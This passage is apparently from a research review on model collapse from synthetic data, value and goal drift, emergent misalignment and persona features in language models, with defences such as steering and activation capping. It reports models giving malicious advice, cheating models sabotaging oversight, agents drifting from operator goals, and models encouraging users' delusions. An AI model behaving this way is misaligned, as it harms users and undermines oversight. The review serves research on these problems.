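Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text, then had it read each block of 64 tokens and generate the next 64. They trained the next generation of the model on the resulting artificial dataset, which was as large as the original. They ran the whole sequence five times.

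The measure of performance was perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. The first fine-tuned model reached a perplexity of 34 on real text, which means its predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among 34 equally likely tokens. When later generations were trained without any original text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. In a second version, every generation's training data included a random 10% of the original data, and performance declined only slightly. That version also used ten passes through the data instead of five, so the retained text may not explain the whole difference.

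Later models produced more sequences to which the first model assigned high probability, but also a growing tail of sequences that the first model would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Penalising repetition did not help and roughly doubled the perplexity.

Shumailov and colleagues generated text with beam search, which probably made the narrowing faster because it looks for highly probable continuations and so leaves out rare ones, even if the model has learned them. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that in an earlier version of the study, perplexity rose, fell again and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above that of the first model. The experiment therefore shows that outputs became worse and distorted, but not that they keep declining without limit.

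### Replacing data or adding to them

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared what happens when each generation's synthetic data replace the previous training data and when they are added to the original data and all earlier synthetic data. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The loss on test stories rose with every generation when the data were replaced, but stayed level or fell when they accumulated.

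Accumulation also gives later models more data, which could explain the difference. To test this, Gerstgrasser and colleagues let the synthetic dataset grow to the same size but still discarded all older data. The loss still rose, though more slowly than under ordinary replacement.

Linear regression, the fitting of a straight-line relation to noisy data, shows why replacing old data and accumulating it give different results. Each generation's data consist of the previous fit's predictions plus new noise. Under replacement, every generation's noise passes to the next in full, so the errors add up. Under accumulation, generation i supplies only 1/i of the data, so its noise shifts the fit by 1/i as much and adds 1/i² as much squared error. The total squared error therefore stays below π²/6, or about 1.64, times the first generation's, because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds that value.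 The table gives the expected test error as a multiple of the first model's.

| Generation | Replace, same amount of data | Replace, growing amount of data | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

The bound applies to linear regression, and results for other models were less uniform. Accumulation kept the error of a diffusion model for molecular structures roughly constant over eight generations. The error of a variational autoencoder trained on photographs of faces still rose under accumulation, though much more slowly than under replacement, and details such as glasses disappeared from its images. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written TinyStories, the language models' original dataset. The language-model experiment therefore doesn't test the loss of rare features of human writing, though it does show the value of keeping a fixed original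 dataset.

On the web, new human data also arrive mixed with generated data, and developers often cannot tell them apart. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, analyse this case for bell curves fitted to real and generated data alike. Under accumulation, the expected variance never falls below 1 − 2/n of its original value, where n is the number of real samples at the start, even if all later data are generated. With n = 100, this minimum is 98%. If any fixed share of each new batch is real, the fitted curve eventually converges to the true one.

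However, convergence can be extremely slow. When less than half of each batch is synthetic, halving the squared error of the mean eventually requires about doubling the total number of rounds. When 90% is synthetic, it requires increasing the total about 32-fold.

### What counts as collapse

Part of the dispute comes from differing definitions of collapse, of which Schaeffer and colleagues found eight in 28 papers. In one study they discuss, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The study called this collapse because the error had increased, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues said collapse had been avoided because the error stopped rising.

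A bounded error can still be harmful. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulating too much synthetic data can leave the final model worse than one trained purely on real data. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a theoretical result in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. That result appears to conflict with Turgeman and Tirer's, but in their setting the generated data improve together with the model, which may explain the difference.

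Schaeffer and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the accumulation experiments, argue that the most alarming predictions assume unrealistic training, because developers do not discard existing data after each model. Even under pure replacement, where each model trains only on the previous model's output, the expected number of generations before a single outcome remains is proportional to the number of samples times the entropy of the original data. They calculate that with about a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse.

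That calculation is much less reassuring about rare cases. A fact that appears once has about a 37% chance of disappearing in one round of replacement, whether the dataset has a million sentences or a trillion. Schaeffer and colleagues expect some loss of rare data but consider its extent and speed unclear.

### Countermeasures

The 2026 review by Xie and Hu recommends keeping human data in every round and limiting the synthetic share. Suppose, for example, that every model reproduces a rare kind of text at only 80% of its frequency in the training data. With only synthetic data, 11% of the original frequency remains after ten generations. If human data make up 10% of every training set, the decline stops at about 29%, so the loss is still substantial but not total. If they make up half, it stops at about 67%.

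The amount of human data needed depends on the task and the model. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), the distribution stayed stable with 90% fresh real data in each round. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) uses a geometric analysis to argue that more is needed than earlier work implied.

Xie and Hu also advise developers to record where data came from and to filter out generated content by using watermarks, which are statistical marks hidden in that content. Filtering out unmarked generated text requires a detector. *SynthSentry* (2026) bases its detector on rare features of text because theory predicts that collapse cuts off the tail of a distribution instead of weakening all parts equally. Turgeman and Tirer consider reliable detection an open problem, though their convergence rates suggest that filtering could help considerably even after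 most data have become synthetic.

Developers can also select good synthetic data instead of excluding all of it. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) samples several answers to each generated instruction to estimate the model's uncertainty, and uses it to choose training examples. This gave small but consistent gains over repeated rounds, whereas unselected synthetic data did worse than human data. However, filtering for typical examples removes rare ones, and *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites evidence that biased selection can speed up collapse.

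Other measures in the review change how models generate data or learn from it. These include sampling at a higher temperature, which keeps more rare tokens in the next dataset, and giving rare examples more weight in the loss. Xie and Hu also recommend monitoring variety and returning to an earlier checkpoint when it declines. This works only if the warning signs appear early enough.

### Silent collapse

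Zhang (2026), in *Silent Collapse*, claims that ordinary validation scores can stay stable or even improve while a model is already deteriorating. Zhang proposes two early signs, both measured on a fixed set of prompts. One is falling entropy in the model's next-token predictions. The other is a shrinking change in its average representation from one generation to the next:

‖z_new − z_old‖² / ‖z_old‖²

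where z is the representation averaged over all the prompts.

In five runs with a small language model on TinyStories, the share of synthetic data rose to 100% over the first few generations. Zhang dated the start of the hidden decline mainly by when entropy fell below half its initial value, and the start of visible collapse by when perplexity permanently exceeded five times its minimum. The hidden decline came first in all five runs, by a median of two generations. But the two thresholds are not comparable, because a developer would notice a rise in perplexity long before it reached a factor of five.

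A second experiment used the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. The table compares a run without any intervention to one with 10% real data.

| Generation | Entropy, no intervention | Perplexity, no intervention | Entropy, 10% real data | Perplexity, 10% real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 30.9 | 3.48 | 30.9 |
| 1 | 3.07 | 25.7 | 2.15 | 27.8 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 23.0 | 1.69 | 32.9 |
| 3 | 2.12 | 25.2 | 1.71 | 34.0 |
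| 4 | 1.25 | 50.1 | 1.79 | 33.8 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 208.0 | 2.21 | 29.7 |

Without intervention, entropy began to fall while perplexity was still improving, as Zhang claims. But entropy didn't cross the warning threshold, the halfway mark of 1.74, until generation 4. This warning came late, since perplexity had already more than doubled from its lowest point. With 10% real data, entropy crossed the threshold in generation 2, but the warning was false because the model recovered and ended with a lower perplexity than it started with.

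The evidence better supports the narrower claim that a single validation score could not distinguish generations 1 and 3 of the first run. The two models had almost the same perplexity but very different entropy, and perplexity then improved after generation 1 and doubled after generation 3. The sequence of scores could distinguish them, because perplexity was falling in generation 1 and rising in generation 3.

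Zhang also argues that recovery becomes harder before collapse is visible. After brief retraining with 0.5% real data, models from generations 2, 4, 6 and 8 of one run reached perplexities of 64, 57, 92 and 124. Generation 4 recovered better than generation 2, and recovery clearly worsened only around the time collapse usually became visible.

Zhang's remedy reduces the share of synthetic data when entropy falls. It prevented collapse on TinyStories, with a final perplexity of 11.9. Holding the synthetic share constant at the remedy's average of 27% did slightly better, at 10.9, and a randomly shuffled schedule reached 11.6. Zhang argues that a developer would not know the right constant share in advance, but the experiment gives no evidence that responding to entropy helps beyond using less synthetic data.

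### Outputs, representations and realistic training

Most of these experiments measured outputs rather than representations. Shumailov and colleagues and Gerstgrasser and colleagues examined loss and generated samples. Zhang measured representations, but only how their average moved. If two representations at −1 and 1 shrink to −0.1 and 0.1, their average stays at zero and the measure records no change. It would also record no change in a healthy model whose representations had stopped moving. Zhang leaves effective rank to future work. Xie and Hu write that repeated training on synthetic data squeezes representations into very few dimensions, but one of the papers they cite for this, by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, reports results on test error and samples.

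None of these experiments repeated the pretraining of a large language model on a realistic, growing mixture of human and synthetic web data. The largest language models tested had about 125 million parameters, and Shumailov and colleagues only fine-tuned theirs. Schaeffer and colleagues weigh existing studies by how closely they match realistic pretraining, but do not test it experimentally. These experiments therefore provide no direct evidence that outputs or representations collapse under realistic conditions. Measuring average performance alone would not settle the question, because a model can improve overall while it loses rare cases.

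## Experiments: drift in values, goals and character

The experiments on model collapse mostly measured how well models predict or generate data. A language model can keep that ability and still drift in the opinions it expresses, the goals it pursues or the character it presents. This drift can come from further training, which changes the model's weights and so affects every later conversation. It can also come from the text in the model's context (its instructions, the conversation so far and the results of its actions), which can pull its behaviour away from those instructions while the weights stay the same. Starting a new conversation ends drift caused by the context, but drift in the weights lasts until developers restore the old weights, train the model again or adjust its internal state as it runs.

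### Values across the stages of training

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked the opinions models expressed at many points during training. They asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and sampled five answers to each. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. The paper defines a model's "value" on a topic as the average probability of each stance across its answers.

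Drift magnitude is the change in one of these averages over a stage of training. If support for immigration rises from 0.30 to 0.45, the magnitude is 0.15. Drift time is the fraction of the stage that passes before the average comes close to its highest or lowest point.

Bhatia and colleagues trained four Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on either WildChat, which contains real conversations between users and GPT-3.5, or Alpaca, which contains synthetic instructions and answers. Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' stances early and sometimes strongly. After training on WildChat, the smallest Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. After training on Alpaca, that probability rose by only 0.01, while the probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.15.

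The models took on the leanings of their data. About 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral, and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Imitation is enough to explain this result, since a model could pick up GPT-3.5's non-committal style without any deeper change in what it favours.

Preference training usually follows, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected. Bhatia and colleagues compared three algorithms, PPO, DPO and SimPO, on two standard datasets and concluded that they cause little or no drift, but some of their figures show more. On climate change, support rose by 0.20 under PPO and 0.27 under SimPO, both larger shifts than the 0.15 that fine-tuning on Alpaca produced on immigration.

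They suspected that the standard datasets have little effect because the chosen and rejected answers express similar values. To test this, they generated a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. When training favoured the supportive answers, support for immigration in the smallest Llama model rose by 0.53 under DPO and 0.15 under SimPO, but did not change under PPO. When training favoured the opposing answers, DPO moved the model only partway towards opposition, and PPO again had almost no effect.

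Of the three methods, only PPO had an explicit KL penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model. Weakening this penalty allowed more drift, which supports the view that the penalty kept the model's stances in place, whether or not developers had chosen them.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour far outside the subject of the training data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment.

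Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to eight kinds of advice, including health, law and car maintenance. For each kind, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. The test used 44 other questions, and an answer counted as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Every dataset of wrong answers caused misalignment, and the datasets of correct answers did not. For example, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

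The correct datasets show that fine-tuning on these subjects is not enough to cause the effect. Two further comparisons narrow down the explanation:

- Fine-tuning might simply erase earlier safety training. But a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became misaligned to a similar degree. It started with a score of 7%, which came from a few narrow faults.
- The model might copy a malicious tone hidden in the wrong answers. But o3-mini, a reasoning model, also became misaligned under reinforcement learning, which rewarded its own wrong answers and gave it no examples to copy.

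The size of the effect varies widely. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) measured a rate of 4% in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model after training on insecure code, and 20% to 26% after training on bad legal, medical or security advice. These studies used different models and graders, so their rates are not directly comparable.

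The share of bad data also matters. Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share that was bad. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, but with code it took 75% bad data. They also trained models to cheat on real programming problems. This did not cause broad misalignment by their measure, though the models deceived and sabotaged oversight more often.

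Some of the variation comes from the model before fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment varied between test questions, and that the original model's activations (the numbers its layers compute) on a question could help predict how aligned the fine-tuned model's answer would be.

The graders set incoherent answers aside, so incoherence does not explain the results. But a malicious answer could come from either a changed goal or the imitation of a malicious character, so researchers looked inside the models to try to distinguish the two.

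### Persona features

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's activations down into features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature is a direction in activation space. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity on the test questions had increased most after fine-tuning on wrong answers. They then steered the model with each one by adding a multiple of its direction to the activations or subtracting it.

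The feature with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. They limited the steering in both directions so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent. Several of the other strong features corresponded to sarcasm.

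"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" proposes that a model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, including malicious ones. When the model is then fine-tuned on wrong answers, amplifying a character who gives bad advice makes those answers more probable and so lowers the loss. The same character also behaves badly in other situations. The written reasoning of some misaligned models fits this account, because it mentions adopting a "bad boy persona".

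*Parasite Features* found with addition that successful steering does not by itself show that a model relies on a feature. The evidence here is stronger because the feature's activity also rose without steering during harmful fine-tuning, and subtracting the feature reduced the harmful behaviour. The results suggest that the model is imitating a character more than acquiring a new goal, but they do not rule out a character that consistently pursues its own goals.

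Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering individual features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and returned misaligned models almost to their starting rates. They searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This does not establish that removing the stories would prevent misalignment.

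Other directions work less well. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* used two methods to steer its misaligned Llama model towards honesty. The model's score on an honesty test rose from 46% to 79% with one method and 75% with the other, above the original model's 56%. But making the model more honest did not remove the rest of its harmful character. 24% and 21% of its answers to the misalignment questions, respectively, were still misaligned, about half the rate without steering.

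Persona features might also give an early warning. In the mixed datasets, the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the behavioural test still detected no misalignment. Wang and colleagues had already identified this feature from models they knew to be misaligned, so the result does not show that the method would detect an unknown kind of drift.

### Preventative steering and its alternatives

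A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a specific trait. Researchers calculate it without a sparse autoencoder. To get an "evil" vector, Kaczér and colleagues ask a model the same questions under two system prompts (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), one evil and one helpful. They keep the answers that show the intended character, average the activations for each group, and subtract the helpful average from the evil one.

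Developers can subtract this vector whenever the model runs. Preventative steering instead adds it during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Suppose fitting the training data requires a trait at strength 5, and the original model has it at strength 0. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they supply all 5. If the added vector already supplies 5, the weights don't need to change, and the trait is absent once the vector is removed. If the vector supplies only 3, the weights change to supply the remaining 2.

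Kaczér and colleagues compared this method with several others on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model:

- a KL penalty for moving away from the original model's predictions;
- inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that it is an evil assistant and leaves this instruction out afterwards;
- mixing in 5% ordinary instruction data, chosen at random;
- mixing in 5% selected data, on which misaligned models have a much higher loss than the aligned one, with refusals left out.

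The table gives percentages averaged over the four subjects. The "trained subject" column shows how well the model learned the harmful behaviour in its data. A low figure means the model learned little of that behaviour, but a method that prevents this learning might also prevent it from learning an unusual but legitimate task.

| Training | Misaligned, general questions | Misaligned, trained subject | Incoherent, general questions |
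|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 0.4 | 3.8 | 6.6 |
| Harmful answers, no defence | 18.8 | 35.7 | 18.1 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 19.2 | 1.3 |
| Preventative steering | 0.8 | 22.8 | 4.1 |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 34.6 | 14.0 |
| Random ordinary data | 2.2 | 35.5 | 18.5 |
| Selected ordinary data | 1.0 | 36.3 | 13.4 |

Broad misalignment was lowest with preventative steering and nearly as low with selected data, which still let the model learn its training subject. The figures come from single training runs, so small differences may be noise. Kaczér and colleagues also tested penalizing changes in the model's internal representations, but this had almost no effect on broad misalignment.

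The methods differed in how much they impaired performance on harmless tasks. The KL penalty kept the model from learning arithmetic in which the usual symbols had swapped meanings. With the penalty, the model got at most 1% of the harder problems right, compared with 30% to 38% after ordinary fine-tuning. The penalty did not hurt performance on questions in Faroese, a language in which the model had little prior ability. Kaczér and colleagues also cite evidence that the penalty's protection is fragile, because a little training without the penalty is enough for misalignment to spread.

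Preventative steering failed under reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised a smaller model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 66% to 91%. With weak steering towards evil, accuracy stayed at 66%, and at the strength used in the table it fell to 38%, possibly because the model has to produce its own training answers while the vector disturbs its output. Accuracy reached 88% with the KL penalty and 91% with random ordinary data.

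A model trained with inoculation prompting, such as an instruction to be evil, may behave normally under its default instructions yet become misaligned under instructions that resemble the one from training. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tested this on GPT-4.1 after fine-tuning on unpopular aesthetic preferences. Adding self-reports to the training data worked better than either inoculation or ordinary data, and combining self-reports with inoculation reduced the misalignment under instructions similar to the training one. A test that uses only the default instructions can therefore miss remaining drift.

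Preventative steering also works less well against a trait that the data teach directly. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on examples of sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) or hallucination (invented facts). This raised the traits from 4–34% in the original models to 89–100%. At the highest steering strength tested, sycophancy remained at 28–76% and hallucination at 70–95%. These results are consistent with those of Kaczér and colleagues, who mainly measured how misalignment spread to other subjects, but also found that much of the directly trained behaviour remained.

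Tang and colleagues also found side effects on safety. On one test of harmful requests, steering against hallucination reduced the success rate of attacks from 61% to 22% in the Llama model, and from 72% to 4% and 91% to 6% in the two Qwen models. Fine-tuning on hallucinations had already weakened refusals, so steering may largely have counteracted that damage. Steering against sycophancy had smaller effects, which varied by test. In the larger Qwen model, the attack success rate showed no net change, but compliance on another set of unsafe prompts rose from 42% to 59%. General knowledge and coherence barely changed, so capability tests alone would not have revealed these shifts. Tang and colleagues ran each setting once, so the smaller shifts are uncertain.

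### Corrective fine-tuning

Brief training on good data can reverse much of emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 small steps, which they count as 120 examples. Afterwards, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. When they used correct health advice instead, for the same number of steps, 0.5% were misaligned.

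Recovery was less complete in a wider set of tests, where all the misaligned behaviours decreased but some did not return to their original levels within 180 steps. The model trained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that good data from another subject mainly stop the misalignment from spreading, while good data from the same subject reverse more of the original training.

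The experiment compared the corrected model with the misaligned model before correction, so it shows that the treatment works on this kind of drift, but not that the malicious character has gone. The model could have relearned to present its usual character, with the malicious one still available under different prompts. Wang and colleagues similarly limit their claim and do not expect light fine-tuning to repair every kind of misalignment.

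### Goal drift within one context

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied drift in models whose weights do not change. They had four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) manage a simulated stock portfolio. The system prompt set a goal of either maximising profit or minimising carbon emissions. In one experiment, over 30 trading quarters, the models received news articles and emails that argued for the other goal but never directly told them to change theirs.

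The drift score compares each run with a baseline run without such pressure. If the agent puts 80% of its available budget into stocks that suit its goal in the baseline run and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. When the prompt stated the goal simply, the scores were 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit and 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions. A stronger prompt, which called the goal the agent's "one and only goal" and told the agent to ignore the alternative, removed nearly all the drift.

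In a second experiment, agents given the stronger prompt still drifted when they had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to reducing emissions. Drift increased with the length of the profit phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted only slightly after 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens. Agents failed to sell old stocks that no longer suited the goal more often than they bought new unsuitable ones.

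Arike and colleagues then tested two possible causes of the drift. If distance from the original instructions were responsible, a long block of meaningless text should have the same effect as the first phase, but in most cases it caused much less drift. If agents were copying their own earlier behaviour, changing the content of their earlier replies should affect drift. When the researchers replaced those replies with a sentence of random characters, drift increased with the number of replacements.

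This is evidence for imitation, but Arike and colleagues consider it only suggestive, since most of the correlations between this test and the original drift were not statistically significant. The drift score also has a problem, because an agent that copies the random sentence buys nothing and so gets a high score without pursuing any competing goal.

At the end, they also asked each agent to state its goal. The answers broadly matched the scores. GPT-4o mini usually stated a goal close to the competing one, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. So GPT-4o mini's drift was probably not just a failure to pursue a goal it could still identify. But the agent's trades were still in its context when it answered, so it may have inferred its goal from its own past behaviour.

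### Drift inherited from another agent

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the stock-trading experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under ordinary pressure, all the newer models kept to the profit goal over 30 quarters with only minor fluctuations, while GPT-4o mini drifted.

The newer models did less well when they took over from an agent that had already drifted. Menon and colleagues gave them the record of a 30-quarter run by GPT-4o mini and let them continue for ten more quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before they act usually identified the correct goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the correct goal.

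The score for this experiment depends on what the agent holds at each moment:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 · (suitable stocks − unsuitable stocks) / total budget

The score is 0 if the whole budget is in suitable stocks and 1 if it is all in unsuitable ones. An agent that holds only cash scores 0.5, so the score alone cannot distinguish a competing goal from inactivity. The individual trades are more informative. After a long record that included a change of goal, most models put new money into profitable stocks but did not sell the environmental stocks they had inherited. Menon and colleagues call this drift, although the models seemed to know the correct goal and partly acted on it.

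Unclear instructions explain some of the remaining drift. When the system prompt stated that the budget included stocks the agent already held, GPT-5 mini went from imperfect to consistent adherence after taking over from GPT-4o mini. Most other models improved little or not at all.

Training models to rank system instructions above user messages may not be enough to prevent drift either. Menon and colleagues gave models a system instruction to maximise profit, followed by a user's direct order to reduce emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini followed the system instruction in every run. Qwen3-235B followed it the next most often, even though it readily inherited drift. The Gemini models usually obeyed the user.

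In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 quarters and then continued from its own record after the experimenters changed the system prompt to the emissions goal without announcing it. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude model kept pursuing profit, but the reasoning version of Claude usually switched. The failures to switch are consistent with the models imitating their earlier behaviour, but a model might also have overlooked the changed prompt or chosen to keep pursuing the old goal.

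Inherited drift was weaker in a simulated emergency room, where most models returned to their assigned goal. This may be because ordering a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. The models were assigned to treat insured patients first but were pressured to treat the sickest first. Low drift in this experiment therefore means obeying the operator, which is not always better for patients.

### The Assistant Axis

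A model can also drift from its usual character when it has no specific goal. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction in a model's activations that measures how closely the model keeps to its trained role as a helpful assistant. They had three open models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, answer questions as the default assistant and in 275 other roles, such as consultant, ghost and jester. The Assistant Axis is the average activation for the default assistant minus the average for the other roles.

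They then simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, with another AI model as the user. The models stayed close to the assistant end of the axis during coding and writing tasks, but moved away from it in conversations about emotional problems and in philosophical discussions about the nature of AI.

The measurements show a more immediate response than the gradual build-up that "drift" suggests. The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous position. In one example, a user told Qwen 3 32B to play a broker who deals in illegal financial information. After several ordinary requests for explanations, the model returned to its usual range and refused the next harmful request in half of the samples. The change was thus at least partly reversible within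 the conversation.

Distance from the assistant end of the axis was moderately correlated with harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52). The angel and demon roles were about equally far from that end, but the demon gave more harmful answers. The axis therefore measures how far the model has moved from its usual character, not what it has become or whether it has a new goal.

To limit such departures, Lu and colleagues propose activation capping. If h is the list of activations at a layer, v the direction of the axis with length 1, and τ the lowest permitted position, then

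h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the current position on the axis. With τ = 5, a position of 2 becomes 5, while a position of 7 stays the same. Unlike constant steering, capping changes the activations only when they fall below the limit. They applied it to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of the 80 layers in Llama 3.3 70B.

Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that assign the model a harmful character. With a reduction of that size, a model that had complied with 80% of the prompts would still comply with about 32%. Scores for following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall, and some rose slightly. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the limit using results from these same kinds of test, so the trade-off could be less favourable on new ones.

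The evidence for long conversations consists of case studies. Without capping, Qwen encouraged a simulated user's delusions about having awakened an AI, and Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. When Lu and colleagues replayed the same user messages with capping, the models responded more cautiously and suggested contact with other people. A real user would have reacted to the changed answers, so the replays do not show how the conversations would have developed. The capability tests did not include creative writing, although requests for a particular literary voice were among the messages that moved models away from the assistant. Capping could therefore make models worse at a task that users legitimately want.

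## Experiments: planted and reinforced sub-processes, and attempts to remove them

The experiments on drift changed a model's character as a whole. Steering could weaken the change, but it did not isolate a removable part of the network. Other experiments involve more separable sub-processes. Some arose by themselves, some were rewarded during training, and others were planted by experimenters. No sub-process reported in these experiments both arose by itself and met all three conditions for a parasite.

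### How one circuit displaces another

A circuit is a group of a network's components that together compute something. Circuits can compete, and grokking is a clear example. A network that groks first fits its training examples but does no better than chance on new ones. After much more training, it suddenly gets the new ones right too.

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, looked inside a small network as this happened. Each input was a list of 40 numbers, all +1 or −1, and the right answer was the product of the numbers in three fixed positions. The network had to learn from 1,000 examples which positions mattered. To find the neurons that controlled its answers, the researchers removed neurons in order of incoming weight, smallest first, stopping before any prediction changed.

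Before the jump in accuracy, the network's answers depended on a large share of its 1,000 neurons. Afterwards, they depended on 6 neurons in three runs and 8 in the other two. These neurons had about the same average weight as the rest until shortly before the jump, then their weights grew rapidly. The weights of most other neurons shrank towards zero.

The training loss explains why the old circuit lost its support. For an output f(x) and a correct answer y, it was

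max(0, 1 − f(x)·y)

The hinge loss is exactly zero once f(x)·y reaches 1. When the network has fitted every example this well, only weight decay still changes the weights, and Merrill and colleagues attribute the circuit's shrinking to that decay. They saw the same pattern with weight decay ten times weaker.

This supports only a limited version of the view that training removes what is not needed. The large circuit was useful until the small one replaced it, and the pressure against the large circuit came from a regulariser. Training also did not find the smallest solution, since four neurons are enough for this task and none of the five runs found a four-neuron circuit.

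The result also makes ablation tests harder to interpret. Removing the six or eight neurons during the early phase would probably have changed nothing, yet the network later relied on them entirely. So a component that seems dispensable at one point may not be a parasite.

### A rate law for circuit formation

Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, proposes an equation for how fast circuits form and dissolve. (This Dong is an independent researcher, not the first author of the theorem on pure attention.) The net rate is

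J = N · ν · σ(c) · e^(−βK) − D

- N is the number of places where the circuit could form, such as attention heads without a fixed role.
- ν is how often training makes an attempt.
- σ(c) depends on c, the share of the training data that favours the circuit, and is zero below some minimum share.
- K is the number of missing parts, and β is the cost of each.
- D is the rate at which training breaks the circuit up.

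The exponential assumes that all the missing parts must form together, with no reward for having only some of them. If each part forms in one attempt in ten, three parts form together in one attempt in a thousand. In 32 tests on small language models, removing one part of a circuit left a median of 17% of the ability, while removing a random attention head outside the circuit left all of it.

The physical derivation of the equation relies on an assumption that Dong acknowledges is unproved for transformers. The assumption, called mixing, is that before the circuit forms, random noise in training moves the weights around quickly enough that they lose any trace of where they started. If mixing holds, a network that has trained for 10,000 steps without forming the circuit is no closer to forming it than one that has trained for 100. Waiting times in small networks came close to this pattern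 when the circuit was difficult to form, which is consistent with mixing but does not prove it. The equation is therefore better supported as a summary of measurements than as a law.

Dong also tested what happens to a fully formed circuit when the data no longer support it. A small network learned the circuit while 25% of the data favoured it, then trained for 30,000 more steps with that percentage changed.

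| Share of data that favours the circuit | 25% | 6% | 2% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits that survived, out of 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

With no supporting data, the ability fell to chance within 200 steps. The rest of the data contained 24 other skills, more than the network had attention heads. In related experiments on formation, Dong found that a skill needed a minimum share of the data to form only against this kind of background. There was no minimum when the filler was random tokens or a single skill that the network learned quickly. Competition for the same components therefore seems to matter more than lack of use.

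Larger models also have redundant components. In the smallest language model, removing either of two attention heads soon after the model learned to copy repeated text destroyed that ability. In the models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, several heads shared the ability by the end of training, and removing any one of them made almost no difference. A useful component can therefore look like a parasite because others compensate when it is removed, as with the attention layers of Chinchilla.

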